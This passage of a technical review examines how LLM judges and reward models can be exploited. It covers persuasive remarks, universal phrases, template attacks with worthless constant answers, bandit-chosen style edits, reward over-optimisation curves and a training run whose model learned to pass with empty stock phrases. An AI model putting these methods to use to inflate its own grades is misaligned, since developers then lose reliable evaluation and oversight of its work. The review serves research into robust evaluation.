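|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity: the writer's effort deserves a fair return | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity: a logical judge would naturally agree | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority: an expert has checked the solution | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
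| Flattery of the judge | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority: most people agree with the solution | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity: the writer worked under hardship | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores and includes the cases where the score fell. Hwang and colleagues leave those cases out of their averages, so appeals to pity and to majority opinion appear to raise scores when on average they lowered them. GPT-4o gave the persuasive version a lower average score in 28 of its 42 cases. But an attacker would avoid the remarks that lower scores, and an appeal to reciprocity still raised GPT-4o's scores by as much as 4.2%.

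These effects are small. The most successful single remark raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. The scores without any remark are more worrying. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave wrong solutions an average of 4.20, while GPT-4o gave the same solutions an average of 2.92. By the reasoning behind the Kaggle contest, this gap of 1.28 points means that at least one of the averages must be wrong by 0.64 points or more, about twice the effect of the most successful remark.

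The averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. A mean rise of 0.1 points could come from one answer in ten gaining a point, or from one in fifty going from 0 to 5.

Larger models weren't consistently harder to persuade. The smallest judge, LLaMA 3.2 1B, was among the most vulnerable, but persuasive remarks worked more often on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 than on the 8-billion one, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. Appeals to consistency raised scores by about 4% with Qwen 2.5 72B and by just over 2% with the 14B version. The newest judge in the study dates from April 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

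Persuasive remarks still worked when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, an appeal to consistency raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some remarks but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect, because the judge often included the remark in its reasoning.

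Pairs of remarks raised scores much more than single ones. With the same judge, the consistency and identity remarks together raised scores by 7.8% on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Seven remarks can form 120 combinations of two or more, so testing each remark alone misses most of the possibilities, even if the list contains every remark that matters.

### Errors in the judge that counts successes

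In the experiments above, researchers can tell whether a trick worked from the change in the grader's score. Researchers who attack chatbots, by contrast, usually need an LLM judge to decide whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, so the judge's errors affect the reported success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four chatbots and used one judge to select answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers. By the paper's counts, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

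The researchers gave four other judges a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged only slightly better, at 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Accuracy varied with the attack, the chatbot and the kind of request:

- One judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful answer a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack on Llama-3.1-8B.
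- Another judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests, and about 58% of Gemma-27B's.
- Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, out of 100, raised average accuracy to 70%.

These results measure performance on difficult answers, because the first judge had already removed obvious refusals, which the other judges might well have classified correctly. A judge whose accuracy is close to chance on this set can still be useful on a more ordinary one.

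The researchers correct a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. If the reported rate is 80% and the judge's precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack draws up to 10,000 answers to a request and looks for one that the judge flags, so the judge has thousands of chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. The correction accounts only for false alarms, because nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had rated safe.

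Using several judges did not solve the problem. Their average scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The judges often made the same mistakes. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Checking whether a committee of judges agrees, which is the remedy for attacks through content, therefore fails when the judges share a weakness.

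### What a good result on a list means

A fixed list is well suited to comparing graders because every grader gets the same answers and tricks. A difference in lift can't come from one group of testers being more inventive, as it could if ETS repeated its 2001 challenge with new writers. But the comparison holds only for the tasks in the test. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which applies a reusable set of changes to judges' inputs, found no judge that was robust on every benchmark. On one benchmark, Claude's results varied least and Gemini's most, and on another the order was reversed.

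A list is also useful for regression testing, or rerunning the same tests after each change to check that old faults haven't returned. The ETS patent describes measuring the lift and then adjusting the scorer, for example to flag answers more than four standard deviations longer than average. Running the same tricks on the adjusted scorer would show whether the change had worked.

But if every trick fails, the developers have learned nothing definite about W, because the list covers only a small part of the answers that the rules allow. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* therefore treats one minus the attack success rate as a measure of robustness only for a fixed family of attacks and a fixed procedure. A judge that withstands 95% of the attacks on a list won't necessarily withstand 95% of the attacks tried by someone who has read the list and is looking for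 others.

Repeatedly hardening a grader against the same list of tricks can also make the list less informative. After developers add the length rule, very long answers stop fooling the grader and the results improve, but an attacker who knows the rule can pad an answer to just under the limit. Developers can partly guard against this by hardening a grader on some tricks and testing it on others. Li and colleagues tuned their instructions on one trick and tested them on two more, but all three came from the same list. They did not test the instructions against an attacker who knew the defence and could rewrite an answer to get around it.

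## Experiments that search for exploiting text automatically

An attacker who can see a grader's scores can run a search program that uses each score to choose what to try next. The program can adapt to the grader even if nobody has guessed the grader's weaknesses. The attacker decides only which texts the program may try, what it should maximise and when it must stop. The four searches below range from trying single words to repeatedly rewriting whole answers.

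### Every possible one-word answer

If the set of allowed answers, A, is small enough, a program can run the grader on every answer. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten publicly available reward models. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols), with about 128,000 in the reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, scored every token as the answer, and sorted the tokens by reward. The method needs only the model's scores and one query per token.

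A small Gemma-based model gave its top score, 4.56, to "LOVE" and its lowest scores, around −9.6, mostly to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both models gave some ordinary words for minority groups scores near the bottom, so the search also found undeserved low scores.

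Exhaustive search is the only method in this section that gives an upper bound. The program graded every token, so no one-token answer to this question scores above 4.56 with the Gemma-based model. To calculate W, the largest over-score, the researchers would also need a reference quality for every token, which nobody has.

The closest human comparison the researchers found was EloEverything, a website whose visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of about 7,500 things, people and concepts. On a reworded question, the average correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average between pairs of models was 0.55. Five models put "unconditional love" first, but one chose "sports bra" and another the book title *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they see pictures,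 so most individual disagreements are weak evidence that a model scored something too highly. Ranking "sports bra" first is stronger evidence.

Some tokens also scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst. A refusal such as "impossible" might suit both questions. But one of these tokens was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. It can hardly be both the best and the worst thing ever, so at least one of its scores is too high.

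An exhaustive search, which is certain to find any exploiting answer, is practical only for one-token answers. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65 billion two-token answers, which would take 76 days to grade at 10,000 a second. Three-token answers would take about 53,000 years.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that requires the model's full weights. It starts from placeholder text, uses gradients to pick promising token swaps, tests them, keeps the best one and repeats. The number of tokens stays the same throughout.

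With the same model and question, very short answers of this kind scored up to 9.45, more than twice the best possible score for one token. The winning text was just an ordinary positive word with a formatting mark and a full stop. Developers usually train reward models so that a difference in scores predicts which answer people would prefer, by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

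where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the formula holds here, a lead of 4.88 points means that about 99% of raters would prefer the formatted word to the best single token. That isn't plausible for two answers of about the same quality, so most of the lead must be over-score. The exact maximum for one-token answers was a poor guide to answers only slightly longer.

With about twenty tokens and a question that no longer asked for one word, the search reached 9.68 from one starting text and 9.34 from another. The result depends on the starting text, so both figures may be far from the true maximum.

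### One phrase that raises every score

An attacker who wants to raise many scores would rather not run a new search for every answer. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for a universal phrase, one that raises the score of whatever answer it follows. For N training answers, the search looks for the phrase p with the highest average score:

(1/N) Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ + p)

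Their method is a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty phrase.
2. Add each word in an English word list to the phrase in turn, and grade the training answers with the result.
3. Keep the word that gives the highest average score.
4. Repeat until the phrase has four words.

The search never revisits an earlier word. For finer feedback, it calculates an expected mark from the judge's probabilities for the marks 1 to 5.

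The researchers trained on 40 summaries of 20 passages. Testing every word in a 100,000-word list on all 40 summaries would take 4 million gradings per added word, which is impractical against most commercial judges. They ran the search on a surrogate, a stand-in for the real target, using FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

On passages that the search had not used, the four-word phrase raised the surrogate's average score for summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. The averages for the 16 systems that wrote the summaries all ended between 4.62 and 4.77, so the scores barely distinguished the systems any more. Raina and colleagues emphasise the change in rank, from an average of 8.5 out of 16 to 1.03. The change in rank makes the attack look stronger than it was, because the systems' averages started between 3.61 and 3.79, and a gain of 0.2 points would have put almost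 any of them first.

The same method was much less effective when the judge compared two summaries. The attacked summary's chance of winning rose from 50% to 51% for overall quality and to 57% for factual consistency. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so the phrase had to make it prefer the first summary in one order and the second in the other. This explains at most a small part of the resistance, because the attack became only slightly stronger, if at all, when Raina and colleagues fixed the attacked summary's position.

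Transfer to other judges was uneven. The phrase learned on FlanT5 raised Llama-2's average score for summaries from 3.74 to 4.44, but it lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral's from 1.92 to 1.83. These results don't match the paper's abstract, which describes maximum scores irrespective of the text. Transfer worked better on conversational replies, where phrases aimed at the continuity score misled all the judges. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases than to longer ones, perhaps because the extra words suited only FlanT5.

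When Raina and colleagues tried to improve the finished phrase for summaries with GCG, which requires more access to the model, the average rank worsened from 1.03 to 2.42.

### An answer that ignores the question

The search in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) began with a worthless answer from a "null model", which returns the same text to every question.

The researchers attacked three benchmarks, using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge for all of them. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto compare each answer with one from a reference model, while MT-Bench scores each answer from 1 to 10. Answers that were the same for every question and contained only self-praise or a request to win had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval.

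Two additions changed this. The first was a hand-made template that imitates the layout of the judge's form, so that the judge mistakes part of the answer for the material it should grade. The second was a prefix found by random search. The search changes parts of the prefix at random, runs the judge on several training questions with the constant answer in each position, and keeps the change if the judge becomes more likely to choose that answer. It needs the judge's probabilities but not its weights. The search used training questions from a public collection and had no access to the benchmarks' questions.

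| Benchmark | Template alone | Template and searched prefix | Best verified model before October 2024 | Search steps × training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% | 384 × 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% | 384 × 10 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% | 96 × 8 |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 | 64 × 4 |

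Most of the gain came from the template, which raised the length-controlled win rate from under 1% to 76.8%. The search added another 9.7 percentage points. An earlier attempt that used text found by search, without a template, had not worked on GPT-4, so the search seems to have needed a person's idea to start from.

With Meta's Llama-3 models as judges, most of the wins came from the search instead of the template. The template alone won 2.9% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with the 70-billion-parameter one. After 8,192 search steps, the rates were 95.4% and 95.1%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the template worked on GPT-4 because GPT-4 follows instructions better. The search on Llama was 21 times as long as the longest one on GPT-4, so the results don't show how well an equally long search would have worked on GPT-4.

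If the constant answer deserves a 1 on MT-Bench, its over-score is 8.55 points out of a possible 9. As with BABEL's essays, the search came close to W because the scale has a maximum score.

The length-controlled win rate was meant to make the evaluation harder to exploit by correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. Because the worthless constant answer is short, the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

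These results also weaken the advice Raina and colleagues drew from their experiment, to defend a judge by having it compare answers. In two of the three benchmarks, the judge already compares answers. Having to beat another answer limits a phrase that makes an answer look better, but a template can avoid that limit by making the judge misread the comparison.

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tried a null-model attack once, without a search, on five newer judges. The attack raised average scores by 0.42 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 1.09 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Those averages mix marks out of 9 with win-or-lose judgments, so they can't be compared with the 9.55 on MT-Bench. The increases suggest that newer judges are still vulnerable to this kind of attack, but they don't show how high a score a new search could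 reach.

### Learning which edits a judge rewards

The main attack in the paper by Yang and colleagues leaves the answer readable. Their program, BITE, starts from a competent answer and chooses repeatedly among eight edits:

- making the answer longer
- making the tone more cheerful
- adding formatting such as headings or bold type
- adding an emoji
- recasting the answer as structured data
- adding an invented citation
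- claiming that other people approve of the answer
- inserting an irrelevant fact

Researchers call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also has some information before each play, which here is the question and the current answer.

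Each round of BITE has five steps:

1. Pick one of the three best answers found so far, at random.
2. Turn the question and that answer into a list of numbers, x, that roughly captures their meaning.
3. Choose an edit with a rule named LinUCB, and have a small language model carry it out.
4. Send the edited answer to the judge, and record how much the score changed.
5. Update the estimate for that edit, and keep the three best answers.

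The search runs for 25 rounds. It needs one score from the judge per round, and no probabilities or weights.

LinUCB gives each edit b a value and chooses the edit with the highest:

value(b) = x·θ_b + α√(xᵀA_b⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted gain, with weights θ_b that the program learns from earlier rounds. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, scaled by α. The matrix A_b records which answers have already had this edit, so the bonus shrinks as the program tries the edit on similar answers.

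In a simplified, invented example, the program chooses between two edits and represents every answer identically, as x = 1, with α also set to 1. After n tries, the predicted gain is the total gain so far divided by n + 1, and the bonus is 1/√(n + 1).

| Round | Value of lengthening | Value of adding headings | Choice | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Lengthening (tie) | +1 |
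| 2 | 0.50 + 0.71 = 1.21 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Lengthening | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Headings | +2 |
| 4 | 0.33 + 0.58 = 0.91 | 1.00 + 0.71 = 1.71 | Headings | |

In round 3, the program tries headings because it hasn't tested them yet and lengthening has just failed. By round 4, it has evidence in favor of headings. The real program can also learn that an edit helps some answers but not others.

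Yang and colleagues tested BITE on five judges released between late 2024 and mid-2025. The average gain across different kinds of test ranged from 1.35 points with Llama-3.3-70B to 2.01 with Qwen3-235B. When the judges scored out of 9, the average score rose from 6.35 to 8.55 on AlpacaEval's questions and from 6.09 to 8.50 on Arena-Hard's. Scores rose more on questions with factual answers than on questions of opinion, although style should matter least on factual questions. On a benchmark for automated paper reviewing, the gain was 2.16 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 0.24 with o3-mini.

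Only part of this gain is over-score. BITE reports the highest score found during its search, and if a judge's marks vary at random, the best of many will beat the first even when the edits do nothing. If that random variation had a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 marks would be about a point above average. Some of the edits may also make an answer clearer.

A comparison in the paper helps with both problems. The researchers ran the same 25-round procedure with only one kind of edit, a rewrite for fluency and clarity. This version benefits equally from picking the best score, yet BITE gained 0.6 to 1.0 points more on marks out of 9. That difference is a more cautious estimate of how much the eight edits inflate scores, though it will be too low if the clarity rewrites also gained undeserved marks.

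The gain in score can also understate the over-score. This happened wherever BITE added an invented citation, because that lowers the reference quality even if it adds only one line to a long text. Yang and colleagues describe all eight edits as preserving the meaning, and overall similarity between the original and final answers averaged above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. But GPT-5 rated the similarity of answers with invented citations at just 0.72.

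The learning rule contributed little. When the program chose edits at random, it gained only 0.04 to 0.12 points less. Yang and colleagues report that BITE won or tied 91% of direct comparisons with random choice.

Their mathematical guarantee doesn't help at this budget either. It limits the regret, the total gain lost by not always choosing the best edit, to a quantity that grows as dK√T, plus a term for the linear model's errors. Here d is the length of x, K the number of edits and T the number of rounds. Their text-encoding model produces 384 numbers, so with eight edits and 25 rounds, dK√T is about 15,000 before constants, far more than 25 rounds could lose on a nine-point scale. The guarantee is also only relative to the best choice among BITE's eight edits, so it implies nothing about W.

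### Whether longer searches find worse exploits

Yang and colleagues report the clearest figures on search budget, from a side experiment. They compared BITE with JudgeDeceiver, a gradient-based attack that needs the judge's weights, and stopped JudgeDeceiver at several points. The table gives the average gain in score.

| Attack and number of steps | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (small distilled version) |
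|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeDeceiver, 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JudgeDeceiver, 100 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0 |
| JudgeDeceiver, 200 | 0.82 | 1.44 | 0 |
| JudgeDeceiver, 300 | 0.82 | 1.59 | 0 |
| JudgeDeceiver, 600 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| BITE, 25 | 1.48 | 1.91 | 2.00 |

On two of the judges, gains kept growing with the budget, though not steadily. With Llama-3-8B, the gain didn't change between 200 and 300 steps, and a tester who took this for the limit would have missed the later rise. The samples may have been small, since 0.73 and 0.82 match 8 and 9 successes in 11 trials, so the exact shape of the curves means little.

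In the last column, JudgeDeceiver found nothing in 600 steps on the DeepSeek model, while BITE found a gain of 2.00 in 25 rounds. A tester who ran only JudgeDeceiver might have concluded that the judge was sound. According to Yang and colleagues, JudgeDeceiver's gradient attack fails because it is meant to control the first words of the judge's response, and this model always writes out its reasoning first. A less demanding attack can beat JudgeDeceiver, so it doesn't supply an upper bound on attack performance, although Yang and colleagues present it as a test of that bound.

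The two budgets are hard to compare because a gradient step can test many candidate texts, while a BITE round tests one. The table still suggests that the choice of method matters at least as much as the number of steps.

The other experiments also show that changing what the search may explore can matter more than searching for longer. When Christian and colleagues went from one token to a few, the best score they found doubled. Zheng and colleagues made no progress with GPT-4 until they added the template, after which a few hundred steps were enough to beat every verified model on AlpacaEval.

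Longer searches did help within each method, but with diminishing returns. In the experiment by Raina and colleagues, the first two words of the phrase raised the average score for summaries by 0.71 points and the next two raised it by 0.30. The second gain may be smaller only because the average had already reached 4.44 after two words, on a scale that ends at 5. Reward models have no fixed top mark, so they would be better for studying the effect of budget, but Christian and colleagues report only the end points of their gradient searches. Extending any of these curves beyond the largest budget tried would also require statistical assumptions that the experiments don't test.

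### Whether fluent text limits the damage

Developers often hope that a perplexity filter will block adversarial text found by automated search. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under a language model. Strings of odd words should have high perplexity, so a filter might force attackers to write normally.

The perplexity filters in these experiments worked poorly. Raina and colleagues call theirs fairly effective, but they tested it on equal numbers of attacked and untouched texts and chose the threshold that did best. For one two-word phrase, it caught 99% of the attacked summaries but also flagged about 85% of the untouched ones. It did better against a four-word phrase in conversations, where it caught 85% of the attacked replies and flagged about 23% of the untouched ones. Zheng and colleagues set their threshold just high enough to pass all of GPT-4's ordinary answers.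 The hand-made template's perplexity was low enough to pass too, though no human reader would take it for a normal answer.

BITE's answers do read normally, and they were harder to catch:

- A detector for hidden instructions caught every one of the ordinary prompt-injection attacks and none of BITE's answers. This isn't surprising, because most of BITE's edits contain no instructions.
- A second model read the judge's explanations, looking for signs that style had influenced the score. It flagged 79.5% of attacked answers and 80.8% of untouched ones on AlpacaEval, and 2.8% and 6.4% on Arena-Hard.
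- A statistical correction for length and formatting left the scores almost unchanged.
- Switching at random between three wordings of the judge's instructions cut the average gain from 3.11 points to 1.77.

Rewriting every answer in a plain style before grading worked much better. The attacked answers' lead over the untouched ones fell from 2.20 points to 0.38 on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on Arena-Hard, which is good evidence that most of the gain came from style. The defence also lowered the untouched answers' score on Arena-Hard by 0.64 points. The search that produced the attacked answers ran against the undefended judge, whereas an adaptive attack would search with the rewriting step in place.

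BITE's readable exploits gained a little over 2 points out of 9, while the unreadable constant answer's over-score on MT-Bench was 8.55 out of a possible 9. BITE had less room to gain because it started from answers that already scored above 6, and it got 83% of the points still available on both sets of questions. Requiring a decent answer shrinks the exploit by raising the reference quality. Requiring natural prose is a separate restriction, and in these experiments it mainly made the attack harder to detect.

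However, GPT-4 rejected nearly all of the self-praising constant answers that Zheng and colleagues tried, which were fluent but worthless. The persuasive remarks that Hwang and colleagues added to wrong mathematics also gained little. People wrote both sets of texts without a search, so these results show only that fluent exploits are hard to find by hand.

A tester could settle the question by starting BITE from wrong solutions to mathematics problems, like those Hwang and colleagues used. If 25 rounds of editing raised their marks close to the maximum, requiring fluent text would give very little protection. If the marks stayed low, readable exploits would be less effective than unreadable ones as well as harder to notice, at least within 25 rounds. The eight edits still cover only a small part of what a fluent writer could do, and a model trained as an attacker could try more.

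### Transfer between judges

Exploits found by automated search transferred much better to new questions than to new judges. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the prefix that Zheng and colleagues trained on public questions won 95.4% of the time on AlpacaEval, compared with 99.8% when they trained it on the benchmark's own questions. Keeping the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret offered little protection in their simulation, where a prefix trained on paraphrases of the instructions still won 92.1% of the time under the original wording.

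Most of the answers that BITE tuned to one judge did not raise the score with another. All five judges tended to reward length and italics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B rewarded special characters while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them. Answers tuned to Qwen3-235B worked comparatively well on other judges, but answers tuned to those judges worked poorly on Qwen3-235B. Yang and colleagues suggest that other developers may have trained their models on Qwen's output and so passed on its preferences, but they don't test this.

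Poor transfer is somewhat reassuring for a developer who keeps the judge secret and limits queries to it, but it is not evidence that the judge is robust. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the template that had beaten GPT-4 had a win rate of only 0.4%, while a search run directly against Llama-3-70B reached 95%.

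## Experiments that train a model to exploit a grader

BITE, the null-model attack and the universal phrase all change an answer but not the model that wrote it. Reinforcement learning changes the model, and a developer who trains a model on a grader's score is searching for exploits whether or not anyone intends it. A model's average score is the sum of its average quality and its average over-score:

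E[g] = E[q] + E[g − q]

Training raises the grader's score, which is the output's quality plus any over-score. A point of over-score counts as much as a point of quality, and the model tends to learn whichever is easier to gain.

Training also searches over a very large number of answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models against LLM judges for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 answers per step. In a full run, the judge graded at least 1.2 million answers, whereas BITE used 25 answers per question.

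### How far training moves a model

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by how far the trained model, π, has moved from the original, π₀. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over answers y written by the trained model

The logarithm is natural, and the unit is the nat. If the trained model always gives one particular answer that the original gave once in 1,000 tries, the KL is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Best-of-n sampling also changes the distribution of answers, and its KL depends only on n:

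KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the original model. KL measures how unusual the new answers would have been for the original model, not how bad they are. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is based on KL, so it penalizes a rare exploit much more than a common one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as optimisation increases its KL divergence from the initial model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference and had it label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large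 one.

At first the reference score, or true reward, rose along with the grader's score. Later it fell while the grader's score kept rising, which researchers call over-optimisation. With d as the square root of KL, two formulas fitted the change in true reward:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is how quickly optimisation improves answers at first, and b is how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the improvement.

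The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero, which is at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers. These values of a and b are invented, because the paper only plots its own. For simplicity, the table also assumes that the grader's score rises by a·d.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL | d | Grader's score | True reward | Over-score |
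|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

Under this assumption the over-score is b·d², or b times the KL. It grows from the first extra answer and does not change suddenly at the peak. The peak is where the over-score starts to grow faster than the grader's score. A developer who sees only the grader's score would notice neither the over-score nor the peak.

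For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The KL values at the two peaks are not comparable, because reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n does for the same change in reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model in many small steps, some of which increase KL without affecting the score.

The fall in true reward rules out the most innocent explanation of over-score. Suppose that the grader's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of an answer then rises in proportion to its score, by a fixed share:

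share of the gain that is real = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real no matter how hard the search, so true reward would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it fell in their experiments mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the model's scores were less reliable on such answers. Errors with heavier tails than normally distributed noise could also make true reward fall.

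The paper uses a riddle to show how noisy the process is for a single answer. The riddle asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 selected the right answer, a sponge. Best-of-100 selected a confused description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The large reward model correctly rated the tornado much lower than the sponge, but it rated the answer about potholes that best-of-30,000 selected slightly above the sponge. The large model, used as the reference, was also a flawed grader, so the curves do not count exploits that both models scored too highly.

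Several of the findings are useful to anyone choosing a grader:

- Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to learn from, a reward model was barely better than chance, whatever its size.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion.
- A KL penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

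### Later tests of the curves

In the original paper, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it by drawing up to 60,000 answers, and it predicted the result well.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula fitted again, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, had a similar error. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support the formula's logarithm.

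Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They proved an upper bound on the real improvement, for a simplified case in which quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The bound combines two limits. A model that moves K nats from a starting point with no information about quality can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the best possible use of the data is equivalent to picking the best of about 2pM relevant answers, which gains about σ√(2·log(2pM)). Once K exceeds log(2pM), the data contain no more information for the search to use.

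In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model trained on these labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close for a statistical test to distinguish. For the larger reward models, the test favoured √(log M) when the labels had no noise. When noise changed a third of the labels, the curves explained only about 95% or 96% of the variation.

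Both curves imply that more data helps slowly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning, but did not train any language model against the graders. Their search could therefore only choose among the 8,192 answers per question that the original model had written. Their bound limits how much answers can improve, but not W.

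Gao and colleagues warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### A training run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run in which a model learned to exploit its judge. The model was trained on reasoning problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw each problem, the model's answer and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the two answers matched. During the run, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The model had stopped solving the problems and was writing only stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

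With a yes-or-no grade, an empty answer that passes earns as much as a correct solution, so training favours whichever passes more often. If a model solves half of its problems and a stock phrase passes two times in three, training favours the phrase. The model then produces empty answers that are over-scored by as much as the scale allows, without any attacker being involved.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten worthless answers on five sets of questions. Some of the answers were a single punctuation mark or a blank space, and others were stock phrases in several languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of answer and question set.

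| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for checking answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained for checking answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B, retrained | 0.8% | 5.4% |
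| Master-RM-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The commercial judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. The contrast between the columns matters more than the ranking. General-Verifier has a lower average than GPT-4o, but it accepted one phrase on 87% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A model trained against it with reinforcement learning would tend to find that phrase and use it every time.

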